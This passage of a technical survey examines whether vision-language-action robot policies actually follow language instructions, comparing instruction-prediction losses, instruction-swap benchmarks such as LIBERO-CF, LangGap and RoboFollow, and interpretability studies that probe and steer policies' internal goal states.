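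For the i-th example in a batch of B, r_i is the average state of the reasoning tokens and a_i is the average state of the action tokens. Sim measures how similar two states are, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between states. The loss is low when each r_i is more similar to its own a_i than to the other action states in the batch. A second term does the same for r_i and a context state that summarises the images and the instruction.

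Losses of this kind give a lower bound on mutual information, and MIRTH's plan can contain information about the instruction because the reasoning tokens come after the instruction. However, this mutual information isn't conditional on the scene, so if the other examples in the batch come from different scenes, a plan that only identifies "the table with the eggplant" is enough to find the right match. The action states are also internal to the network and come after the reasoning tokens, so the plan and the action states can carry the same scene features.

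Targeting the vision shortcut would require a batch with examples from the same scene but different instructions. MIRTH was designed for other purposes, mainly planning without hand-written explanations and remembering objects that the camera can no longer see. Sun and colleagues report near-perfect success on LIBERO, but this is weak evidence that the policy uses language, because three of the four LIBERO suites can mostly be solved from images.

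### Describing what an action changes

*Language-Forcing*, the humanoid method, aligns predicted video features with generated text. During training, these features have access to a noisy version of the recorded movement, unlike LangForce's scene-only queries. A frozen vision-language model generates the text by comparing two camera frames 0.96 seconds apart and describing what the robot has achieved and what is likely to happen next. The additional loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the video features and an embedding of this text.

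The comparison with and without this loss is cleaner than any for LangForce, because both versions start from the same pretrained policy and use the same demonstrations and settings. Over seven simulated tasks, with 240 trials each, average success rose from 68.4% to 79.2% with the loss. Over five tasks on a real humanoid, with 30 trials each, it rose from 53.3% to 71.3%. The simulated comparisons use a single training seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

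Tests of different texts suggest why it helped:

- Replacing the progress descriptions with captions of the future scene lowered success to 73.6%.
- The task instruction was the least useful of the three kinds of text.
- Swapping descriptions between recordings of the same task lowered success to 63.2%, which is worse than using no language loss.

The swapped descriptions still concerned the right task but no longer matched what the robot was doing. So the benefit comes from describing the present moment accurately, for example that a hand has just grasped a door handle. An instruction such as "open the door" stays the same throughout a recording, so it can't do this. The method seems to be a good way to teach a policy which physical changes matter, but teaching it to choose between two possible tasks is a different problem.

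### Letting language choose among actions

BayesVLA, which Xu and colleagues proposed before LangForce, applies Bayes' rule to the structure of the policy:

π(a | s, l) ∝ p(a | s) · L(l | s, a)

The first factor proposes actions from images alone, and the second scores how well each one fits the instruction. The scoring network takes the instruction as input and outputs a probability for each candidate action, so the method, unlike LangForce, doesn't have to generate the instruction's words.

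In the first stage of training, the policy learns what it can do in a scene. In the second, it learns how to use language to choose among those possibilities. For grasping, the first stage is AnyGrasp, a pretrained model that finds feasible grasps in an image. After the gripper makes contact, a separate generator produces complete movements, and the second stage adds language to that generator.

Suppose AnyGrasp gives a cup a probability of 0.7 and a bowl 0.3, and the request is "fetch the bowl". If the scoring network gives these grasps 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.035 and 0.27, so the robot reaches for the bowl with 89% probability. In this design the score depends on the action, so two grasps in the same scene can receive different scores for the same instruction.

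Xu and colleagues report that BayesVLA generalises better than earlier methods to new instructions, objects and environments. Lian and colleagues object that it needs separate training stages, while LangForce trains everything together. But separate stages let the robot learn to grasp and move from recordings without those recordings determining which object it reaches for.

It doesn't completely remove the vision shortcut. The scoring network also receives image features, and AnyGrasp doesn't account for which objects people usually asked for in the robot's training data. If every scene with an eggplant came with a request for the eggplant, the scoring network could learn to favour eggplants and make little use of the request.

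## Do the reported gains show that agents obey the instruction?

A robot that completes more tasks may have become better at listening or simply better at grasping. Its success rate is the product of two probabilities:

success = P(attempts the requested task) × P(completes it, once attempted)

If a robot follows the instruction 80% of the time, and completes the task in 75% of those cases, it succeeds 60% of the time overall. Following the instruction every time would raise overall success to 75%, but so would raising the completion rate to 94% with no change in how often the robot follows the instruction. Lian and colleagues note that most VLAs can succeed mainly through manipulation skill when the scene has only one plausible target.

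### How far a robot gets without language

In three of LIBERO's four suites, the scene is mostly enough to identify the task. Even the fourth, Goal, requires little language understanding. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small policies that had no language encoder and received a task number instead of a sentence. These policies scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. The first three scores are within a point of the best published results.

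These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of several checkpoints using the test suite itself. The final checkpoints scored between 88.0% and 99.4%. A task number is also a kind of instruction, so the policies didn't have to guess the task. But to do well on Goal, a policy only has to distinguish ten sentences, which doesn't require learning what "stove" means.

SimplerEnv's four tasks use different objects, so the objects on the table identify the task without the instruction. Lian's images-only policy still failed there almost completely. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate small policy for each task, without language, on simulator demonstrations whose starting positions were very close to those in the test. These policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts in total. SimplerEnv is evidently hard because most policies learn from real recordings and then have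 to act in a simulator. Gains like those of LangForce and SALT could therefore occur without any change in how well the policies obey instructions.

One SimplerEnv scene does allow an instruction swap. The usual instruction is to stack the green block on the yellow one, and Jiang and colleagues reversed it. Over 288 attempts per policy, success fell from 20.8% to 9.7% for CogACT and from 25.3% to 16.0% for InternVLA-M1. Two stronger policies changed less, with X-VLA falling from 59.7% to 53.1% and DB-MemVLA rising from 44.8% to 47.6%. If the success check followed the new instruction, this suggests that the stronger policies use the colour words. But the paper describes the check as fixed, and if it still required green on yellow, the result would suggest that they ignore those words.

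Many reported gains are also small. From the published scores alone, Jiang and colleagues could show statistical significance for only about 20% of the claimed record scores on LIBERO and SimplerEnv.

### Taking the words away from a navigator

In Room-to-Room, an agent that has learned how buildings are laid out should beat the 13% success rate of random movement, even without language. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018) trained agents with some of their inputs removed and argued that these agents are a fairer baseline than random movement.

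*Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2021) instead masked or altered particular words in the instructions. Indoor agents used both object and direction words, while outdoor agents relied mostly on direction words. Such tests show that certain words affect the route, but not that an agent given a different instruction would follow it.

Room-to-Room is still better evidence of obedience than most of LIBERO, because its test buildings are new to the agent. The best agents now reach 85% in those buildings, so they must be relying heavily on the description. The gains of two or three points from instruction-prediction losses are harder to interpret, since the agents could just be guessing better where routes usually go.

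An instruction swap would help here too. Researchers could start the agent twice from the same position, each time describing a route to a different room, and count how often it reaches the right room both times.

### Changing the instruction and nothing else

Several benchmarks now do this for robot arms:

| Benchmark | What stays fixed | What the instruction asks for | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
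| LIBERO-CF | LIBERO's scene layouts | 50 tasks that were rare or absent in fine-tuning | Touching the named object; completing the task |
| LangGap | LIBERO's starting scenes | 59 new tasks | Completing the task |
| RoboInF | The scene and the robot's starting position | 6 to 12 goals or ways of acting per scene | Completing the task as described |

On the LIBERO-CF benchmark, Fang and colleagues found that VLAs usually carry out the old training task. The benchmark also records whether the gripper touches the requested object. π0.5 touched it in 30.8% of trials but completed the requested task in only 13.2%, so it failed in more than half of the trials in which it touched the right object. Contact is a lenient measure, since an arm can touch both objects in one trial or bump into one by accident.

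The same experiments show why a test of obedience should change the instruction rather than remove it. Without an instruction, π0 succeeded in only 18.5% of ordinary LIBERO trials, compared with 51.7% for π0.5, so π0 seems to depend heavily on language. But when given a new instruction, it completed the old task in 45.0% of trials and the new one in 9.6%. An empty instruction is unusual input and may disrupt a policy that never learned what the words mean. Random sentences have a similar effect. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, they lowered π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object from 98.2% to 64.9%, although the policy mostly kept reaching for the old object when a valid instruction named another.

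**LangGap** comes from Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, who wrote new tasks for unchanged LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each one was feasible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. The result depended on which part of the instruction changed:

| Change | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer action | 3 | 31.7% |
| Object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
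| Description of where the object is | 5 | 11.0% |
| Place to put it | 13 | 0% |

The score of zero covers 260 trials, so it is hard to dismiss. But LangGap counts only completed tasks, so its figures don't show whether the arm returned to the old destination or headed for the new one and dropped the bowl.

Hou and Zhao also tried to fix the problem with more data. Fine-tuning π0.5 on one new task raised its success rate on that task from 3.75% to 90%. This doesn't show that it obeys the instruction, because a policy with only one task to do can succeed without using the instruction. After training on five new tasks together with one original task, π0.5 succeeded in 28% of trials on the new ones. Adding the other 39 original tasks to the training lowered this to 4%.

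When trained on 16 new tasks and no original ones, the policy scored only 6.2% on those 16 tasks. That suggests the training went badly, perhaps because Hou and Zhao adjusted only a small set of added weights, using batches of eight examples. These scores are therefore not strong evidence that varied data can't teach a policy to obey instructions.

*RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence of what varied data can do. It uses eight two-armed tasks in which the instruction can specify details such as which switch to press, which side of a divider to pass or how far to open a laptop. A scripted expert first showed that each instruction was feasible in every scene. "Task success" requires the right final state, and "joint success" also requires the robot to have followed every detail on the way.

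After training on demonstrations of all the instructions, π0.5 achieved 79.3% task success and 52.4% joint success. OpenWAM, a policy that also models how the scene will change, achieved 70.0% and 34.0%. Given the number of instructions per task, a policy that ignored the instructions could average at most about 13% joint success if no single movement satisfies two of them. So both policies used the instruction, though they often missed its details.

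Some details of an instruction are much harder to follow than others. π0.5 sorted blocks in the requested order in 97.2% of trials. When it had to shake a bottle in a particular way, it met the final goal 99.0% of the time but followed the whole instruction only 1.9% of the time. No other system did better on this task, so the required motion may be hard to perform or keep track of, even for a policy that understands the request.

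Good language understanding alone isn't enough either. GPT-6 Astra, which chose from a fixed set of robot skills without training on these tasks, reached 28.9% task success and 17.6% joint success.

π0.5 can sometimes find a newly named object too. *InstructMove* (2026) tested it in 100 fixed scenes and found that it could use a valid description to locate a different target. When one object or destination stood out, though, it might do the same thing whether the instruction was specific, generic or empty.

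### LangForce under changed instructions

Two later papers include LangForce in tests of this kind. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the closer comparison. Its benchmark pairs each training scene with up to 16 tasks. On average, knowing the scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO. Nearly all of LIBERO's figure comes from its Goal suite, whose ten tasks share a scene. They are ten of LIBERO's 40 tasks, so they contribute 10/40 × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits.

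RoboFollow scores intent, which is whether the policy chooses the right object or action, separately from execution. The researchers fine-tuned LangForce and Qwen-GR00T, the ordinary model on which it is based, on the same 800 demonstrations of 16 tasks. The table gives the results in per cent:

| Test | Intent, ordinary | Intent, LangForce | Completed, ordinary | Completed, LangForce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
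| Familiar layouts and instructions | 67.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 35.0 |
| Objects change places | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instructions recombine familiar words | 31.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Both changes | 14.8 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Guo, Xie and colleagues describe LangForce's effect as marginal, but LangForce did worse than the ordinary model in most of these comparisons. In familiar conditions, it chose the right task about as often but completed far fewer tasks. Both policies also failed almost completely when objects changed places, as expected if they had learned to link each instruction to a location.

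The lack of any gain is a fairly serious problem for LangForce. With 16 equally likely tasks, the scene leaves 4 bits of uncertainty about the task, so a loss that actually rewarded information about the instruction would have plenty of room to help. The result fits the earlier observation that LangForce's ratio term never receives an action. Still, the table gives only one result per model, and LangForce might need different settings on such a small dataset.

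Xu and colleagues report a better result for LangForce on LIBERO-PRO. When the instruction named a different object in an unchanged scene, LangForce succeeded in 48%, 10%, 11% and 15% of trials on the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites, while π0.5 never exceeded 1%. When the objects changed places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded less often than π0.5 on the first three suites (11%, 10% and 4%, against 20%, 17% and 38%).

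Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce adapts poorly to a new layout because it relies too much on language. That's possible, but the comparison with π0.5 can't show that LangForce's loss made it more responsive to language, because π0.5 uses a different vision-language model and different pretraining. Xu and colleagues' own method, APT, has no instruction-prediction loss. It first learns movements from images and then adds language. APT uses the same family of vision-language model as LangForce and got the same 48%, 10% and 11% when the instruction named a new object, though only 3% on Long. A better vision-language model could therefore explain much of LangForce's advantage over π0.5.

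### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues tested another method by instruction swap. It changes no weights in the original policy, which makes the comparison cleaner. Their method runs the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_scene + ω (a_full − a_scene)

Here a_scene is the movement predicted from images alone, a_full is the movement predicted with the instruction, and ω is 1.5 for π0.5. Suppose the policy predicts position 0 for the gripper from images alone, and the instruction shifts that prediction 4 centimetres towards the bowl. The robot then moves the gripper 6 centimetres towards the bowl.

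When a separately trained images-only policy supplied a_scene, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%, and its success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. So part of the failure came from instructions affecting the movement too weakly, and this could be improved without training the original policy to predict its instruction.

RoboFollow found the reverse with a similar technique. Even at ω = 1.2, π0.5's intent score in familiar conditions fell from 93.6% to 55.9%. Guo, Xie and colleagues explain that when a scene allows many tasks, the prediction without language is a poor guess among them, so subtracting it mostly adds noise. The technique seems to suit scenes where the policy has one dominant habit.

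### A comparison that would isolate the effect

To find out whether an instruction-prediction loss causes obedience, researchers could train one policy with the loss and another with its weight set to zero, keeping the starting weights, demonstrations, architecture and amount of computation the same. They could also train a third policy to predict equally long text that describes the scene but not the task, which would show whether practice at producing language is enough to cause obedience.

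The demonstrations could show the arm fetching only cups in some scenes, only bowls in others, and include demonstrations of each in a smaller set of scenes. The arm would then learn to fetch either object, and the mixed scenes would let the loss reward using the instruction to choose between them. Testers would put a bowl in one of the cup-only scenes and ask for it. They would also move the objects around to detect a policy that has only memorized locations.

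*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) uses its RoboTwin-IF benchmark to test whether policies follow instructions. The benchmark pairs instructions that differ in exactly one respect, and both runs start from identical images, object positions and robot states. Any systematic difference in behaviour must therefore come from the words.

For each trial, researchers should record which object the arm reaches for first and, separately, whether it completes the task. They could measure motor skill by repeating the trials with only the requested object on the table. To detect a rise from 30% to 40% in correct first reaches, they would need about 350 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. They would also need several training runs, because more trials with one trained network can't show how much the result depends on chance during training.

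If the loss makes the arm follow instructions better, the arm should reach for the requested object more often, while its success rate when only one object is present stays about the same. If the arm reaches for the wrong object as often as before but drops fewer things, the loss has improved the arm's grip.

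## When the instruction can be read from inside a policy, does it steer the policy?

Swapping the instruction can show that an arm fetched the wrong object, but not why. If an arm brings tomato sauce when someone asks for barbecue sauce, its network may not have encoded the new name, or it may have encoded the name but acted on the scene instead. A loss that makes the network represent the instruction could help in the first case but would help little in the second, because the network already represents it.

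### Four tests for a goal variable

To count as a goal variable, an internal state should pass four tests:

- Readability: someone can decode the instructed goal from the state, in the part of the network that computes the actions.
- Control: changing the state, and nothing else, changes the goal the policy pursues.
- Persistence: the state lasts as long as the task does.
- Transfer: the state still works for new pairings of scene and instruction, for instance when the requested object stands somewhere new.

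Researchers could record a robot arm's internal state while it follows the instruction "fetch the bowl", then write that state into the network when the instruction is "fetch the cup" and both objects are on the table. If the arm goes for the bowl, the state passes the control test. If the bowl has moved since the recording and the arm goes to its old position, the state fails the transfer test.

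### What a probe can show

A probe tests only whether the instruction can be read from the policy, and even a high score can mislead, because the probe is itself a trained model and the score may reflect what it memorised. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe trained to name each word's part of speech from a language model's activations could simply learn that "walk" is a verb, even if the activations don't encode the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

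In a control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. The language model can't have learned them, so the probe has to memorise them. The researchers then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), we can't tell from a score that low whether the probe found the property or exploited something else. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes at predicting parts of speech, with similar accuracy.

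This check is poorly suited to robot instructions. Suppose each instruction names one of ten objects and the probe reads the tokens of that instruction. The probe can learn a random label for "milk" as easily as the label "milk", so selectivity will be about zero however the policy represents milk. It is more useful to probe the part of the network that computes actions.

Even a highly selective probe can't show that later layers use the information it decodes. To show that, researchers have to intervene by changing the internal state and watching what the robot does.

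### Policies that encode one object and fetch another

*Encoded but Not in Control* combines probes with an instruction swap. The researchers took instructions such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" and replaced only the object's name. The new object was always visible and within reach, and in LIBERO-Object it had also appeared in training. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table shows which object the arm clearly tried to reach or handle, in per cent of trials:

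| Setting | Policy | Named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Poor motor skill can't explain this, because the arms usually completed the old task. GR00T N1.7, for example, put the original object in the basket in 90.9% of the LIBERO-Object trials.

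The researchers then probed the two VLAs on 60 scene-object pairs, with six named objects in each of ten scenes. They averaged the activations of the instruction's tokens and trained a linear probe on the averages to identify the named object. The probe was almost perfectly accurate both before and after the policies learned the robot tasks.

That result is not very surprising, because the instructions differed only in the object's name and the probe read the tokens that spell it. The average of the raw word vectors, before any layer has processed them, would probably be enough to tell ketchup from milk. So the result shows that the network didn't lose the name altogether, but not that the name reached the part that computes actions.

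The instruction did have some effect on the policies' predicted movements. The researchers applied each policy's output layers to its intermediate states to see what movement it would have made at that point, a method the paper calls an action lens. Naming another visible object changed the predicted movement more than naming something absent from the scene, and a random sentence changed it most. This analysis covers only one successful run per policy, and it measures how much the prediction changed, not whether it moved towards the named object.

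The paper also estimates how much each kind of input contributes to the action through attention. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The corresponding shares in GR00T N1.7 were 18.5% to 23.4%, 13.5% and about 12%. It's hard to say whether these are too small. A policy that follows instructions could also have a low share, because choosing between two objects takes only one bit of information, while the images have to guide the whole movement.

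**What fine-tuning changes.** The most suggestive finding concerns how π0.5 organises its instruction representations. The researchers broke the activations down into 12 components, using the same 12 before and after fine-tuning. For each one, they calculated how much of its variation only the scene or only the named object could explain:

U_scene = R²_both − R²_object

U_object = R²_both − R²_scene

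Here R² is the fraction of the variation that a simple model explains from the scene, the object or both. If the object alone explains 70%, the scene alone 10%, and both together 80%, the object's unique share is 70% and the scene's is 10%.

After fine-tuning, the scene's unique share rose and the object's fell for all 12 components, at every analysed layer from the second onwards. The object's name was still present but accounted for less of the variation, as expected of a policy that learns a vision shortcut. The paper says none of this establishes a causal mechanism.

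### How the instruction reaches the arm

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, looked for the route by cutting connections. In π0.5, a vision-language model first processes the images and the instruction together, and the action expert then reads the result and generates the movement. Shi and colleagues blocked attention at one stage or the other and measured success on LIBERO, in per cent:

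| What they blocked | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Exchange between images and text | 11.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Action expert reading the text | 96.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 39.0 |
| Action expert reading the images | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Goal suite is the informative one because its tasks share a scene. When images and text couldn't exchange information, success on that suite fell to about the level of always doing the same task. But the action expert didn't need access to the text, so the image tokens must already contain information about the goal when it runs.

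The apparent exception, a drop to 39.0% on Long, may have little to do with the instruction, because blocking the text also removes the markers at its start and end. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the instruction's own tokens, π0.5 lost just 1.3 points.

The attention shares in *Encoded but Not in Control* measure only what the action expert takes directly from the instruction tokens, so they would not capture a goal that arrives through the image tokens. The paper also probes those instruction tokens, which π0.5's action expert can largely do without. Probing the image tokens or the action expert itself would better test whether the instruction can be read from inside the policy.

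The instruction doesn't influence actions by the same route in every policy. OpenVLA, which generates actions as tokens, failed every trial when it couldn't use the text while generating them.

Cutting a connection shows that the policy needs it, but not which goal it carries, so these experiments don't address control. They can also put a network into states that didn't occur in training. On Long, blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to 0%, but also blocking the action expert's access to the text raised it to 71.5%. Removing more information probably helped because the damaged text was disrupting the action expert.

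### Supplying a goal from the inside

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a direct test of control. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then edited the activations at the instruction's positions to resemble those that the real instruction produces. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the edit in the table below replaces the activations with their recorded average. For the others, it adds the average difference between the real instruction and the filler. The tasks come from LIBERO-Goal, except for SmolVLA's, which come from LIBERO-Object, and the figures are success rates in per cent:

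| Policy | Filler | Real instruction | Filler with edit | Filler with random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 | 93 | 91 | 4 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 92 | 88 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 2 | 96 | 56 | 3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 | 91 | 93 | 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20 | 100 | 27 | 20 |

Four of the five policies carried out a task that nobody had named. In π0.5, even a crude version of the edit, which added one vector at every instruction position, worked 75% of the time. When the edit came from a different task, π0.5 completed the intended task in only 2 of 150 trials, so the content of the edit mattered. This is good evidence that, in these four policies, a state inside the vision-language model can select the goal.

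This result doesn't show that the state can override the scene or another instruction. The filler contains no request, and the paper says it didn't test edits against a competing instruction. The edits also came from runs in the same scene, so the result doesn't show whether they transfer to other scenes.

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, got similar results with π0. For each task, Li averaged the activations of the instruction tokens over 20 demonstrations and added this average while the policy ran with a blank prompt. The success rate rose from 28% to 94% on LIBERO-Object, from 16% to 82% on Goal and from 23% to 81% on Spatial.

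### Where reading and steering come apart

The layer where a probe reads the goal best may differ from the layer where editing the goal steers the policy. In π0.5's vision-language model, a classifier identified the goal with 56.4% accuracy at the input end, and its accuracy peaked at 76.4% at layer 13. But the edits that worked were at layers 2 and 5, and a pilot at layers 9 and 13 found none that steered the policy. One likely reason is that the goal has already spread to other tokens by the later layers, so changing it at the instruction's positions comes too late.

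The action expert is an even clearer example. Goal accuracy at its last layer was 62.6%, so the goal is at least partly readable where π0.5 computes its actions. The researchers found the 20 of 1,024 activation dimensions that best distinguished the tasks and replaced them with values from another task. The arm still completed its original task every time for three of the five pairs of tasks, and in 67% of trials for a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 dimensions made the arm fail completely on four of the five pairs.

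So the dimensions that best revealed the goal didn't determine it. They may have reflected the movement instead, since a probe can recognise a task from the way the arm is about to move. The goal could also be stored redundantly, so that changing 20 dimensions isn't enough to change it.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* turns a probe into a way of steering. A linear probe estimates some feature of the behaviour from the average activation x, as wᵀx + b. To move this estimate to a target value c, the smallest possible edit is

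u = (c − wᵀx − b) w / ‖w‖²

If the estimate is 0.2, the target is 0.5 and ‖w‖² is 4, the edit adds 0.075 w, and the new estimate is exactly 0.5. The edit is certain to change the probe's reading, but its effect on the robot's behaviour has to be tested. In tests with π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm, such edits made the robot's behaviour meet the chosen constraints more often, while the robot still performed its tasks.

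Much of this work steers how the robot moves. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) found internal directions related to concepts such as speed and changed the robot's motion by activating them. This passes a control test for speed, but it doesn't determine whether the robot picks up a cup or a bowl. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, later studies have also changed which object π0.5 picks up, one of them with an empty prompt.

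### Goals or remembered places?

In one experiment, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* overwrote the last two layers of π0.5's action expert with activations recorded during another task. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm's movements followed the other task rather than the current one. On a real arm, the researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old location. When two blocks had changed places, it stacked them in the wrong order.

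The paper concludes that these policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates. This experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because overwriting the last layers leaves the current scene almost no way to influence the movement. According to an appendix, the policy outputs exactly the recorded action if it also starts from the same random noise. The intervention is therefore close to playing back a recording, which would go to the old location whatever the policy had learned. Without the intervention, the same policy reached for the object in its new place.

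Li's experiments with combined tasks are a better test of transfer. π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, but it usually failed when asked to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Over 20 such tasks, it succeeded 9% of the time. Li then blended the average activations T₁ and T₂ of the two familiar tasks. The formula simplifies to adding

(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

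where α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. At the start, this pushes the policy towards the first task and away from the second. Halfway through it adds nothing, and by the end the push has reversed. Success rose to 83%.

This shows that π0 has states for parts of tasks that can work in new combinations. But the policy didn't combine them on its own. Li chose the two tasks and set the speed of the transition, making it faster for a task where the wine bottle stood near the bowl. Li also found that policies reach for the place where the named object stood in training, even when it has moved. The state for "cream cheese" may mean something closer to "the place where the cream cheese usually is". In that case, the policy would succeed in tests with new combinations of tasks but fail when the layout changed.

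### Does the state last?

The researchers reapplied all of these edits at every step, so the results don't show whether an edit's effect would persist. Some indirect evidence suggests that the goal signal is stable. Li's averages cover whole demonstrations, from the first approach to the final placement, and a single average was enough to guide the entire task.

Most VLAs, though, don't need to store the instruction, because they receive it again each time they plan the next stretch of movement. If someone changed the internal state only once, the next pass through the prompt would presumably restore the old goal. The test matters more for agents with memory, such as the navigator AuxRN or the agents of Lampinen and colleagues that had to work out a rule and apply it later.

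### What an instruction-prediction loss would have to add

The instruction can already be read from inside ordinary policies, so a loss that only makes it readable would change them little. A predictor attached to the tokens that the probes read in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 would soon have very little error, and would then send almost no gradient to the policy.

Several ordinary VLAs have a state that selects the goal when nothing competes with it, but they lack one that still does so when the scene suggests a different task. An instruction that can be read from inside the policy doesn't provide such a state.

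The best case for these losses is one in which the predictor has to infer the instruction through the action. Suppose the instruction can influence the action only through an internal state h, and the predictor sees the scene and the policy's chosen action. Then h must carry at least as much information about the instruction as the action does. Because h is the only route, copying the whole "bowl" state into a "cup" run in the same scene must produce whatever the policy does when asked for the bowl. A low prediction loss, beyond what the scene alone allows, means that the policy acts differently when asked for the bowl than when asked for the cup. Training would therefore push towards an h that both reveals the instruction and controls the action, at least in the training scenes.

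Training a policy to predict its own instruction wouldn't ensure that the word "bowl" leads the robot to the bowl, so the demonstrations or a frozen predictor still have to tie actions to the meanings of instructions. It also wouldn't ensure that the policy transfers to new layouts.

Kurita and Cho's navigator comes close to this design, since the instruction affects its choice of move only through how well each move predicts the instruction's words. LangForce's action queries are a suitable bottleneck, but its ratio term uses them in a branch where they haven't received the instruction.

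The interventions on VLAs described here used policies that had learned their robot tasks by ordinary imitation, so they can't show what an instruction-prediction loss would change. To find out, researchers could train policies with and without the loss and intervene on both. For example, suppose the demonstrations in one scene only fetched cups, and the arm still reaches for the cup when asked for the bowl. Researchers could replace the policy's internal state with one recorded under "fetch the bowl" in a scene where people had asked for both objects.

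If the arm now went for the bowl, later layers could use the internal state, but the prompt had not set it strongly enough. An instruction-prediction loss on that state might then help. If the arm still went for the cup, those layers were following the scene regardless of the state, and only a loss that reaches the action could correct them.
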